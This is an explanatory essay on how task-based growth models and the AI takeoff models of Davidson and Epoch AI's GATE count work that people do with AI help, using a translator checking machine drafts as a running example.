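# How AI growth and takeoff models count work that people do with AI help

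## Tasks, automation and assistance in growth models

Economists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect economic growth mostly use task-based models. A task is a unit of work, such as translating a page or welding a seam. The economy's output depends on many tasks, and much technical progress consists of machines taking over tasks from people. Several forecasts of how fast AI could transform the economy depend on one number from such a model, the share of tasks that AI can do.

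Standard growth models treat a task as either automated or done by people, but a task done with AI help can fit neither category well. For example, a translator at an agency might once have taken an hour to translate a page from German into English. Now a language model writes the English in a few seconds, and she spends twenty-five minutes checking it against the German and correcting idioms and figures. (The times are only illustrative.) The model writes nearly every word the client will read, which is a decent reason to count the translation as automated. But the agency can't double its output by renting twice as many chips, because she still has to check every page.

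### How output depends on tasks

The either-or rule behind those boxes is older than current AI. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) wanted to explain the large and lasting differences in output per head between countries. In his model, an innovation reduces the labor needed for production but requires more capital, so it is profitable only in countries that are already productive. In Zeira's 1995 working paper of nearly the same title, the machine does the same job as the worker it replaces. That assumption was probably accurate enough for studying which countries buy the machines.

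Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the rule to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The quantity of task i equals L_i, the labor assigned to it, if no machine can do the task, and K_i, the capital assigned to it, if a machine can. Capital here means machines, including computers. In the simplest version, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general technology and α reflects the share and importance of the tasks that machines do. Raising α from one third to two thirds doubles long-run growth, so the result depends heavily on which tasks are counted in α.

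That version predicts too much. Automation went on throughout the twentieth century, and yet growth rates and capital's share of income stayed roughly flat for most of it. One repair is to let people invent new tasks while machines take over old ones. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) the two processes can keep pace with each other, because automation makes labor cheaper to produce with, and that discourages further automation and encourages new tasks. Aghion and colleagues choose a different repair, which the AI forecasts also use: they make the tasks depend on one another. Leaving aside a multiplier for general technology, the formula is

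Y = (∫ Y_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output and Y_i is the quantity of task i. The integral adds up all the tasks, which modelers lay out along a line from 0 to 1. The exponent ρ sets how well plenty of one task makes up for scarcity of another. Economists call this the constant-elasticity formula, because ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1/(1 − ρ) whatever the quantities are. With ρ equal to 1, any task can replace any other and output is simply their average. With ρ below zero the elasticity is below one, and the tasks are complementary: they cannot easily stand in for one another, so the scarcest ones limit total output. (Readers who look the formula up in Aghion and colleagues' chapter will find ρ > 0 printed beside it. That is a misprint, which Charles Jones has corrected by hand in his own copy.)

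An economy with only two tasks, translating books and printing them, is enough to show the effect. Each task takes up half the line. People start by producing one unit of each, so output is 1. Then machines take over the printing while translation stays at one unit. With ρ = −1 and ten times as much printing, output is 1/(½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1), or 1.82. Other values of ρ give very different results:

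| Units of printing | Output, ρ = 0.5 (elasticity 2) | Output, ρ = −1 (elasticity 0.5) | Output, ρ = −2.33 (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 1.82 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Without limit | Without limit | 2 | 1.35 |

When ρ is negative, a very large quantity raised to the power ρ is close to zero, so the printing term drops out of the sum and output depends only on the translation term. In the last column, the machines raise output by at most 35 percent, however many presses the economy buys.

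Retraining the printers as translators raises the limit without automating translation. There are then two units of translation instead of one, and the limit in the last column rises from 1.35 to about 2.7. Aghion and colleagues find the same effect in the full model, where automation concentrates a fixed number of workers on fewer tasks and so acts like an improvement in labor. But a limit remains as long as people still do something essential. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines eventually do nearly everything, but workers still earn around two thirds of GDP because their few remaining tasks are indispensable and expensive.

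Everything in the last three paragraphs requires ρ to be negative, and there is some disagreement about that. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, need an elasticity above one because they continually add new tasks to the economy and assume that producers adopt every one, which wouldn't be profitable if tasks were complementary. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, accept this logic but avoid the conclusion by keeping the list of tasks fixed and treating an invention as a new procedure for an old task. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

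They give two kinds of evidence for their elasticity of 0.3. The first is a set of estimates of how easily capital replaces labor across the whole economy. A meta-analysis argues for a mean of 0.3, and recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, such estimates are an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. The second is the share of income that goes to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of value added in US private business that pays for information technology rose to about 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0. An elasticity below one predicts that things will take a smaller share of income as they become cheaper and more plentiful. The falling share is decent evidence for the sign of ρ in the past, but weaker evidence for its exact value once AI starts doing tasks that no machine did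 before.

### Automated tasks and assisted labor

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe automation as something that enables capital to replace labor in tasks that labor used to do. Jones and Tonetti define it as the switch from labor to capital in producing a task, and they spell out when the switch happens. In their model

Y_i = ψ_k K_i + ψ_l L_i

where ψ_k is how much of task i one unit of capital produces and ψ_l how much one unit of labor produces. A firm compares what a machine produces per dollar of rent with what a worker produces per dollar of wages, and gives the whole task to the cheaper one. As machines improve, the comparison tips over for one task after another.

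The plus sign means that machines and people can work on the same task at the same time, but only separately. If the machine translates a thousand pages and the translator eight, the agency has a thousand and eight pages. The machine finishes its pages without her, so the agency can get more pages by buying more capital. A task therefore counts as automated if AI can do it in place of a person, so that more computing power yields more of it without more human time.

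The translator does assisted labor, meaning work in which AI produces part or all of the output and a person prompts, checks or corrects it. Adding the machine's contribution to hers misdescribes this work, because a draft isn't fit to deliver until she has read it. If the machine produces twice as many drafts and she reads no more than before, the extra drafts can't be delivered.

One could count the software's help in ψ_l, as making the translator faster. Jones and Tonetti instead write that a computer raises ψ_k in the tasks that computers already do, and does not make labor better in a task that people perform purely with labor. On their account, the worker gains because her own task is complementary to the computers' tasks. This settles an old argument about whether a better computer counts as better capital or better labor, and it is quite natural for payroll software. For the translator,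 it means that her software has to count as capital doing a task of its own, and the modeler has to say which task that is. The tilling example raises the same problem, because a GPS-guided tractor often has a driver.

Aghion and colleagues call their division of tasks "stark" and say they chose it to keep the model simple. They mention an alternative in which every good takes both capital and labor, and automation shifts the weight towards capital, but they do not develop it. Nakamura and Zeira point out that even labor tasks use some capital, such as buildings, and show in an appendix that labor's share of income declines more gradually when the model includes this.

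Applying the either-or rule to data also requires deciding which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti put this question to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for each industry and year, and they themselves call the measurement heroic. The answer is fairly clear for a combine harvester, but it's much less clear what the right answer would be for a translation agency in 2026.

### Three meanings of partial automation

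Arguments about these forecasts easily go astray over the phrase "partial automation", because people use it for situations at three different levels.

In growth theory, the standard meaning of a partially automated economy is one where machines do some tasks, such as printing, and people do the rest, such as translating. Models represent the share of tasks that are automated as a fraction between 0 and 1. This fraction can be 0.3 even if no individual task is 30 percent automated.

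A job is partially automated when machines do some of the tasks that one worker used to do. Nakamura and Zeira give the example of a taxi driver, who drives, makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. A self-driving car takes over only the driving, although the driver may well lose the job anyway. Their model treats a job and a task as the same thing, which they defend as a reasonable simplification. A model that split the job into these three tasks could represent its partial automation and still assign each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine.

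A task is partially automated when a person and an AI produce the same unit of it together. For example, a translator and her software produce a page together, and neither alone could deliver one the client would accept at the same price and quality. The formulas above have no natural way to represent this joint work.

### Why forecasters want a single automated share

The models so far describe what happens to output as machines take over more tasks, but they are much vaguer about when this will happen. Aghion and colleagues take the path of automation as given, and say that economists don't know enough to choose the detailed assumptions that would explain it. An AI forecast has to include something that drives that path, usually computing power.

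Forecasters use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, because programmers keep finding ways to train an equally good AI with less computing power. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example that one FLOP run with 2025 software might be worth ten run with 2020 software. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economy under AI automation by the research organization Epoch AI, cites estimates that the raw compute needed for a given benchmark accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. For the largest training run, effective compute is the money spent on computing, multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys and the efficiency of the software. A large part of the measure's appeal is that forecasters can extrapolate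 each of these three quantities from its history. Research on scaling laws also finds that simple functions of compute predict the performance of AI systems remarkably well.

Growth models also need to link effective compute to the economy. They can do this through the share of tasks that AI can perform, which, unlike a test score, fits into a production function. Davidson measures AI capability by the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighted by their economic value, and remarks that this "dovetails nicely with economic models of automation". *GATE* likewise makes the automated share a smoothly rising function of effective compute. This link allows a feedback loop in the model. More effective compute raises the automated share, which raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. The larger output and better technology then increase effective compute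 further.

This is convenient, but it makes one number summarize a great deal. Davidson concedes that the share will be hard to measure in practice, that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, and that it is unclear at what cost AI should have to perform a task for it to count. Epoch AI lists the availability of data among the things that effective compute leaves out. The share can also rise smoothly even if every task switches to AI overnight, as long as different tasks switch at different times. A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that a model allows for tasks that AI only partly does.

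Growth forecasts can depend heavily on how fast machines take over tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 when they fit the model to the record of US private business, but explodes around 2060 when they fit it to the computer industry, where automation has been fast. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and the two runs differ in more than the pace of automation. Growth accelerates in both runs, but it explodes only when machines take over the last of the tasks that hold output back. It therefore matters a lot whether a task that still needs twenty-five minutes of a person's time is one of those tasks.

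Suppose a translator checks AI drafts instead of translating from scratch, which saves her 35 minutes in every 60. If a model counts her page as zero, meaning not automated, the automated share stays the same as long as someone has to check the drafts. Unless another term in the model captures it, the forecast then omits what AI already adds to her work. The same omission applies to programmers and AI researchers who work this way, and their output feeds back into effective compute. If the page counts as one, meaning fully automated, the model can add computing power to translation as if nobody had to read the result, so it leaves out the bottleneck of her checking. A value in between seems more sensible, but the modeler has to choose it. The time she saves doesn't make the task 58 percent automated, because the share in these models counts only tasks that need no human time at all. How do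 the forecasts change when jointly done tasks count as zero, one or something in between?

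## What counts as an automated task in Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, tracks the automated share of tasks between those points, so its forecast depends on what counts as automating a task. His 2023 summary gives the definitions briefly, and the full *Takeoff speeds report* develops them in footnotes and appendices. On the most literal reading, none of the translator's page counts as automated, though Davidson's wording gives some support to a looser reading in which part of it does.

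### Readily perform and readily automate

In this model, a cognitive task is any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes office work and much manual work. For example, a plumber does cognitive tasks when listening to a pipe, choosing a repair and deciding where to put the wrench, but physically moving the wrench is not a cognitive task.

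AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI performs it, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. The automated share therefore describes what AI could take over, even if organizations haven't made these changes yet. The model leaves out any delay before employers let AI do the work.

Davidson distinguishes between AI performing a task and automating it. AI can perform a task even if there is only enough computing power to run one copy. To automate the task, there must also be enough runtime compute (computing power for running trained AI) to replace everyone who does it. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, if people write a billion e-mails a day, AI automates the task once it can write more than a billion equally productive e-mails a day. In the model, the switch to AI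 happens slightly above that level, where the remaining writers can earn more by doing something else.

This distinction rarely changes the results, because by the time AI can perform a task there is usually plenty of computing power to run it. Price also has little effect. Davidson estimates that renting computing power equal to a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, so he expects AI to be cheaper than people nearly as soon as it is good enough. He concedes that the first AI to do a valuable task may be expensive to run.

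Davidson weights each task by the total pay people earned doing it in 2020. He fixes the year because a task's weight falls once machines do it in huge quantities, as happened with food production. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so 1 percent of tasks is worth roughly $500 billion and 20 percent roughly $10 trillion. He starts takeoff at 20 percent because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI may already be transforming the economy.

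In 2023 Davidson put the share of tasks already automated below 1 percent, because estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. Revenue is a reasonable check on the order of magnitude, but a poor measure of whether AI has replaced people. A translation agency, for example, pays for its software whether or not someone still has to read every page.

### From training compute to the automated share

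At each step, the simulation estimates the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform from the effective compute of the largest training run. In Davidson's best guess, a run equivalent to 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can perform 20 percent of these tasks, and a run equivalent to 10³⁶ FLOP produces AI that can perform all of them, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 10,000-fold difference between the two runs is the FLOP gap.

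The rest of the curve follows mechanically from these two points. Each further factor of ten in compute unlocks more tasks than the one before, and the stretch from about 1 percent to 20 percent is half as long as the gap, which puts 1 percent at around 10³⁰ FLOP. Davidson would actually have guessed a longer stretch. With a longer one, though, some scenarios would imply that the AI of the early 2020s could already do far more than 1 percent of tasks. (He also considers letting AI think for longer to make up for a smaller training run, which brings tasks into the share earlier.)

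The size of the gap is one of the most important inputs and also one of the least certain. Davidson thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible. The *Takeoff speeds report* sets out eight considerations and says how much weight he puts on each, from 1 to 5:

| Consideration | Reasoning | Suggested gap (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for AGI | The whole gap has to fit between existing training runs and AGI | Upper limit only | 5 |
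| Limits of AI in 2022 | A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably not reach 20 percent of tasks | Under about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between domains | AI should master some benchmarks thousands of times earlier in compute than others, and real work is more varied | About 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | Two more steps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two OpenAI language models, might cross the gap for language tasks | About 5 | 3 |
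| Length of tasks | Learning tasks that take a month may need 100,000 times the compute of tasks that take ten seconds | Over 5 | 2 |
| Animal brains | Human brains are only about three times larger than those of chimpanzees | About 3 | 2 |
| Human brains | People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of partly automating work | AI may do little of most jobs until it can do nearly all of them | Smaller | 4 |

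Some of Davidson's reasoning is very rough. He starts from an estimate that a 10 percent larger human brain adds 4.5 IQ points. He extends this to a brain ten times larger and gets about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the training compute, that gap is two orders of magnitude of compute. He then raises the figure a little because AI is much better at some tasks than at others. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

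Davidson includes reliability among the differences between domains, noting that driving demands very high reliability, unlike drafting an e-mail. He also notes that for some tasks it's much easier to verify an answer than to produce one. These are decent reasons to expect AI to master tasks at different times, but in the model they affect only how much training compute a task needs before it counts as automated. If a client needs all twenty pages of a translation to be right and an AI gets nineteen right, the task doesn't yet count as automated.

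### How the share drives output and research

The automated share enters three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each combines capital, labor, effective compute, the level of automation and a term for general productivity. Davidson assumes that research tasks need somewhat less training compute than other tasks, so when AI can automate 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it may already have automated 40 percent of research tasks.

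For software research, the *Takeoff speeds report* first gives a simple version without bottlenecks:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

I is the research input in a year, L is the number of people doing the research, C is the effective compute that runs AI on it, and f is the automated share. The growth rate of research input is a weighted average of the growth rates of L and C, with a weight of f on C, so research input depends only on people when f is 0 and only on compute when f is 1. If C grows at 100 percent a year (continuously compounded, like all of Davidson's growth rates) and f is 0.25, AI adds 25 percentage points to the growth rate of research input. Davidson expects growth in human spending on software research to add the same amount during takeoff.

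Hardware research and goods production use the same formula, but with a fixed share for physical capital, which is 30 percent in hardware research and 50 percent in production. AI can't replace this capital, so automation has a smaller effect in these two areas. The full simulation replaces all three formulas with versions in which tasks are complementary.

Davidson illustrates the effect on output with a toy economy that has no capital. People first do all the tasks, and then AI takes over a share x. The workers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as many workers as before. If AI produces exactly as much per task as these larger groups do, the output of every task rises by that factor, and so does total output. This is the lowest gain, and it is the same for any value of ρ, the exponent that sets how easily one task can substitute for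 another.

The highest gain comes from running an unlimited number of AIs. With ρ below zero, the automated tasks then drop out of the sum, as the printing did in the two-task economy, and only the human tasks hold output back. What remains is

(1 − x)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1 − x) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. For comparison, the last column below uses −2.33, which corresponds to Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3:

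| Automated share | Lowest gain in output | Highest gain, ρ = −0.5 | Highest gain, ρ = −2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.06 times | 1.20 times | 1.09 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 1.38 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 2.7 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 7 times |

Even the lowest gain depends on two assumptions. AI has to keep up as more people work on every other task, and everyone it displaces has to find new work at once and be as productive there as the people already doing it. The first assumption is fairly safe within the model, because a task wouldn't count as automated otherwise. The second is optimistic, and Davidson lists it among the model's limitations.

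The highest gain also requires unlimited computing power and the right value of ρ. Davidson calls the evidence for his value only weakly relevant, and the last two columns show how much the gain depends on ρ once the automated share is large. Limited capital lowers the maximum gain further. His "wild guess" is that if AI automated every cognitive task, unlimited AGIs would raise GDP only about sixfold without more machines and equipment, but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

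### An unreliable AI and a human checker

The translator's software easily meets the first part of the definition, since the agency has changed its workflow, the change is profitable, and it took much less than a year. It is less clear that the software can "perform" the task. The *Takeoff speeds report* lets a task count if it needs a relatively small amount of human work, but the passage concerns people who restructure workflows and prepare suitable inputs, with a limit of one year. That sounds like set-up work, whereas the translator spends twenty-five minutes on every page. "Automate" is stricter still, because AI has to replace everyone at the task and she still does part of it, so on this reading her page counts as zero.

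One footnote points to the looser reading. Davidson asks readers to think of tasks as the "lowest level subtasks", so that he can set aside cases where AI performs only some parts of a task. Drafting and checking are then separate tasks, and if AI does only the drafting, only the drafting adds to the automated share. This reading is probably closer to what he had in mind, and it works well enough for a lot of office work. If software looks up a figure and a person writes the paragraph around it, the two parts are separate.

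Drafting and checking are less separate, because a worse draft takes longer to check. Say the translator used to draft for fifty minutes and revise for ten. Under the 2020 weights, AI gets credit for fifty minutes of every page, but she saves only thirty-five, because checking now takes twenty-five minutes instead of ten. It's also doubtful whether the software performs the drafting at all, since the e-mail example requires the machine's e-mails to be as productive as human ones, and a draft that takes an extra fifteen minutes to fix isn't as good as hers. A modeler who applies that standard strictly would again count none of her work as automated.

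Her case doesn't fit the output formula either. The lowest gain comes from freeing people completely, but she is free for only part of the hour. The highest gain requires AI output to grow without limit, and drafts she hasn't read would pile up. Assisted labor can deliver some of the lowest gain but very little of the highest.

In the sections that define tasks and build the model of automation, Davidson gives no separate term to AI that makes people faster without replacing them. L in the research formula is the number of people, so it stays the same if AI makes each of them work faster. Nothing AI does inside the model can raise the general productivity term, the obvious place to include such help, because the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* treats that term as exogenous.

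Davidson's closest measure of the work people do with AI help is cognitive output. It expresses the combined output of people and AI as the number of remote workers who would be needed to add the same value without AI. If a team with AI makes as much progress in a month as 1,000 people would without it, the team's cognitive output is 1,000. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that people and AI complement each other before AGI, so it's hard to say how much of the result comes from AI alone. Davidson suggests timing takeoff from when AI doubles cognitive output to when it multiplies it by ten.

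This definition covers the translator, since it doesn't matter who drafted and who checked. But the model calculates the number with the same formula as before, L^(1−f) × C^f, which gives just the number of people when the automated share, f, is zero. If a real team doubled its output with AI help but none of its tasks counted as automated, the model would still give a multiplier of one.

Davidson explains in a footnote that software developers hand some of their thinking to calculators and spreadsheets, so his model has computers doing a small fraction of software tasks from the start. He keeps the fraction small because calculators cost very little compared with a developer's salary. Jones and Tonetti treat computers in much the same way, as capital doing tasks of its own. This is sensible for arithmetic, which nobody has to check, but cost is a poor guide to how much an assistant helps.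 A cheap subscription to translation software would get almost no weight by this measure, even if it saved a translator half her day.

Davidson also answers the objection that AI will create new ways of working as well as automate old ones. He suggests treating the new work as additional output from tasks that AI has already automated, and raising ρ if the effect seems large. This approach could represent a company that uses cheap machine translation to publish documents it would never have paid anyone to translate. It doesn't help with the agency's pages, where the human task limits output.

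### Where partial automation enters

Partial automation appears in two of Davidson's arguments. One, which he gives a weight of 4 out of 5, is the last row of the table on the FLOP gap. It concerns work that is hard to divide between people and AI. Preparing a presentation, for example, involves learning about the topic, planning the talk, writing it, checking for errors and delivering it. An AI might be able to write the presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format, which someone would have to produce. If handovers like this are troublesome enough, organizations will automate little of such work until AI can do almost all of it. AI that does 20 percent of tasks would then be only slightly less capable than AI that does everything, so the gap would be smaller.

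The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a toy model. There are 100 low-level tasks, and every larger piece of work needs 90 of them. Partial automation is awkward, so it is possible only when AI can do at least 80 of the 90. If AI learns the low-level tasks one by one in random order, a typical piece of work can be partly automated once AI can do about 89 of the 100, and fully automated once it can do practically all of them. The one-year limit in "readily" strengthens the argument, because an organization with decades to adapt could rearrange its work around a much weaker AI.

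Davidson supports this with a finding by Brynjolfsson (2018) that most occupations contain some tasks suitable for machine learning, but that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit from it. This is good evidence that replacing people in part of a job is difficult. It's weaker evidence about assistance, because a person who stays with the work can manage the handovers. The translator can paste in the German, read the English and fix what is wrong, without needing a special format. Assisted labor could therefore become common long before AI can do 20 percent of tasks by itself, even if the FLOP gap is small. These are compatible on the strict reading, because assisted work doesn't add to the share of automated tasks.

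The other argument is that people in the model move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which is unrealistic. If moving takes time, fewer people will be working to improve AI than in the model, and AGI will come later. Davidson thinks this matters if early AI takes over entire jobs, but less if it takes over parts of jobs and people carry on with the rest.

That seems right for a software engineer in an AI company. If AI writes her code, she can spend the afternoon planning experiments, which is also part of AI research. The remark is less helpful for the economy as a whole, because the gain of 1/(1 − x) requires people to spend the time they save on work that is short of people. The translator will most likely use her spare thirty-five minutes to check more translations, whether or not the economy needs them.

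### The wake-up rule

The automated share also determines how fast people invest. Davidson believes that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI software and hardware in the early 2020s was in the tens of billions. He expects governments, large technology companies and other investors to notice this eventually, a moment he calls "wake up". In the model, it happens when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks, weighted by 2020 value, which he calculates to be worth around $3 trillion a year.

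Several growth rates then change at once. The people and equipment in hardware research grow at about 17 percent a year instead of 4, and the number of people in software research grows at about 25 percent instead of 20. The fraction of the world's computing power used in the largest training run triples every year until it hits a cap, and total spending on computing doubles roughly every three years. The amounts grow at these new rates from their existing levels, with no sudden jump. The *Takeoff speeds report* says this may be too cautious, since spending could also rise by a large amount all at once.

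A threshold is a reasonable shortcut because nobody knows exactly when investors will change their minds, but it ties investment to the replacement of workers, and investors may respond to other things. Davidson mentions that the money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, but he models neither in detail. Both can happen while a person still checks every output. If assisted tasks count as zero, the model may keep investment low when sales of AI assistants are already raising it. Counting them as fully automated would make investment jump earlier.

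## What counts as an automated task in Epoch's GATE model

GATE is less ambiguous than Davidson's wording about how to count the translator's page, because Epoch AI wrote an equation for how much of each task people and AI produce. In that equation, her software adds nothing until AI can do the whole task by itself. From then on, the AI's pages are added to hers, and nobody has to check them.

GATE adopts Davidson's FLOP gap and much of his reasoning about compute, but it replaces the wake-up rule for investment with an imaginary planner. The planner knows in advance how automation will unfold and divides the world's output among consumption, machines, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and warns that the exact numbers are much less reliable than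 the general patterns.

### From compute to the automated share

GATE arranges all labor tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from the easiest for AI to the hardest. If the automated share is 0.4, AI can do every task up to 0.4 and none beyond it. The share, f, follows from effective compute, C:

f = f₀ if C is at most T/10^Δ

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ) if C lies between T/10^Δ and T

f = 1 if C is above T

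T is the effective compute at which AI can do everything, Δ is the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude, and f₀ is the automated share at the start. C is the size of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because AI can use extra runtime compute on hard tasks.

By default, f₀ is 10 percent and T is about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. The gap is just under six orders of magnitude, which is 55 percent of the distance on a log scale between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025. The share stays at 10 percent until C reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, then rises by 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in C. It is 40 percent at about 3 × 10³² FLOP and 70 percent at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Davidson's curve instead gets steeper as compute grows.

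Even with the allowance for runtime compute, the largest training run has to grow more than 200-fold from its size at the start of 2025 before the automated share, f, starts to rise. AI might become far better at helping people draft translations or write code during this time, but f would still be exactly 10 percent. Extra computing power would only add capacity in the tasks that AI could already do.

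*GATE* cites rather weak evidence for where the stretch should end, as Epoch AI admits. Some of that evidence is research predicting that many tasks will be automatable, or "exposed" to AI, within about a decade. Studies of exposure usually include work that AI only speeds up, so the estimate of when automation begins is probably based partly on evidence about assistance.

Epoch AI notes that users could replace the formula with any other curve from compute to the automated share. That would change when each task switches to AI, but each task would still switch completely. An optional add-on makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall at, say, 60 percent, so the planner invests more cautiously. This add-on has the same limitation, because if automation did stall there, the remaining 40 percent of tasks would get no help from AI.

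### The price of a digital worker

Once AI can do a task, the next question is how much of it AI does. GATE answers this in "digital workers", the number of people who would be needed to do the same amount of the task. For task i,

N_i = C_I,i / R_i

where N_i is the number of digital workers, C_I,i the runtime compute that the planner assigns to the task in a year, and R_i the runtime compute that one digital worker needs in a year.

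This assumes that AI does the task alone. If software can translate as many acceptable pages as five people, it counts as five digital workers. The translator's software produces no acceptable pages until she has worked on them, so it isn't clear what number it should get. Davidson's cognitive output at least applies to her case, because it covers a whole team of people and AI.

The compute that a digital worker needs depends on the task and on the largest training run:

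R_i = max(1, C_i/C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9i)

C_i is the training compute the task requires, found by reading the automation curve backwards, and C_T is the size of the largest training run. If that run is big enough for the task, the first factor is 1 and only the second matters. The second factor is the minimum compute for doing the task, which ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest.

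Both ends of the range are rough guesses. Epoch AI based the lower one on optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into typed text. An early program needed up to a million operations per character, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations a year at 20 characters a second. Scanned text from old books often needs proofreading, so even this standard example of an automated task may involve some assisted labor. For the upper end, Epoch AI took an estimate of the computing done by a human brain and raised it by one to two orders of magnitude, reasoning that brains are very efficient.

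If the largest training run is too small for a task, AI can make up for it by using more runtime compute. The exponent m determines how much more and is 2 by default, so if the training run is ten times too small, each digital worker needs a hundred times as much runtime compute. If a task would take more than 100,000 times the minimum runtime compute, which is the default limit, AI can't do it.

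### Adding people and digital workers

The equation that settles the translator's case is very short. If Y_i is the quantity of task i and L_i the number of people doing it, then

Y_i = L_i + N_i if the task is within the automated share

Y_i = L_i otherwise

GATE then combines all the tasks with the same constant-elasticity formula as the other models. Tasks are always complements, and the default ρ is −0.65, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

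Suppose translation lies at 0.4 on the line, so that it calls for a training run of about 3 × 10³² FLOP. There are 100 translators, and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP of runtime compute is available for translation every year. These amounts are made up, but the rest follows from GATE's default settings:

| Largest training run (FLOP) | Runtime compute per digital translator (FLOP a year) | Digital translators | Total, including 100 people |
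|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁹ | AI can't do the task | 0 | 100 |
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 10 | 110 |
| 3 × 10³² or more | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Assisted translation belongs in the first row because AI can't yet do the task without a person. With the software, a page takes 25 minutes instead of 60, so 100 people using it could translate as much as 240 people without it, but GATE counts them as 100. The planner also can't spend runtime compute on the task, because another equation sets that compute to zero for everything outside the automated share.

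The opposite error is possible in the last row. Doubling the runtime compute would raise the total from 1,100 to 2,100, even if no one read the extra pages. GATE has no term for checking or for errors that reach the client.

The rows in between show that output needn't jump when a task crosses the threshold. At first, a digital translator needs so much compute that the available supply can run only a tenth of one. This gradual rise is sensible and makes GATE less abrupt than "all-or-nothing" may suggest, but it comes entirely from the fall in the compute needed to run AI that works alone.

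Epoch AI calls the growth in digital workers the "intensive margin" of automation, and the growth in the share of tasks that are automated the "extensive margin". The intensive margin refers to AI doing more of the tasks it already does completely, not to AI doing a growing part of each task.

A footnote in *GATE* mentions an alternative in which AI progress gradually makes people and AI better substitutes within each task, and Epoch AI says this "would produce similar predictions". Such a model could represent assisted labor quite well. As long as people and AI were poor substitutes, more AI drafts would raise a translator's output, but only up to a limit set by her own time. Epoch AI's claim seems right for the end of the process, when AI can replace people everywhere in both versions. It's less convincing for earlier years, because in the alternative AI would have some value in tasks where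 it has none in GATE. The footnote doesn't include a simulation showing that the difference is small.

Neither of GATE's labor settings covers a translator who stays in her job and translates more with AI help. By default, workers move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Users can also choose the opposite extreme, in which each worker can do only one task and never moves.

GATE also doesn't directly count AI's help with research. In Davidson's model, the automated share raises research input directly. GATE measures hardware and software research by the money spent on it and doesn't track whether people or AI do the work, which keeps the model simpler. Automation therefore affects this research only by making the economy richer and research more worth funding. If a programmer at an AI company gets twice as much done with AI help, the model doesn't directly represent that gain.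 GATE also holds general productivity constant, so AI can't raise it.

### Retries and longer thinking

The extra runtime compute is the only provision in GATE for an AI that isn't quite good enough. Epoch AI writes the adjustment as

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where ι (the Greek letter iota) is the largest multiple of the minimum runtime compute that AI can usefully spend on a task. In Epoch AI's example, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP with 100 times the runtime compute can do the same tasks as a run of 10³¹. With the default limit of 100,000, AI can do tasks that would otherwise need a training run about 316 times larger. The planner pays the extra cost only for tasks that need it, so a high limit doesn't make easy tasks more expensive.

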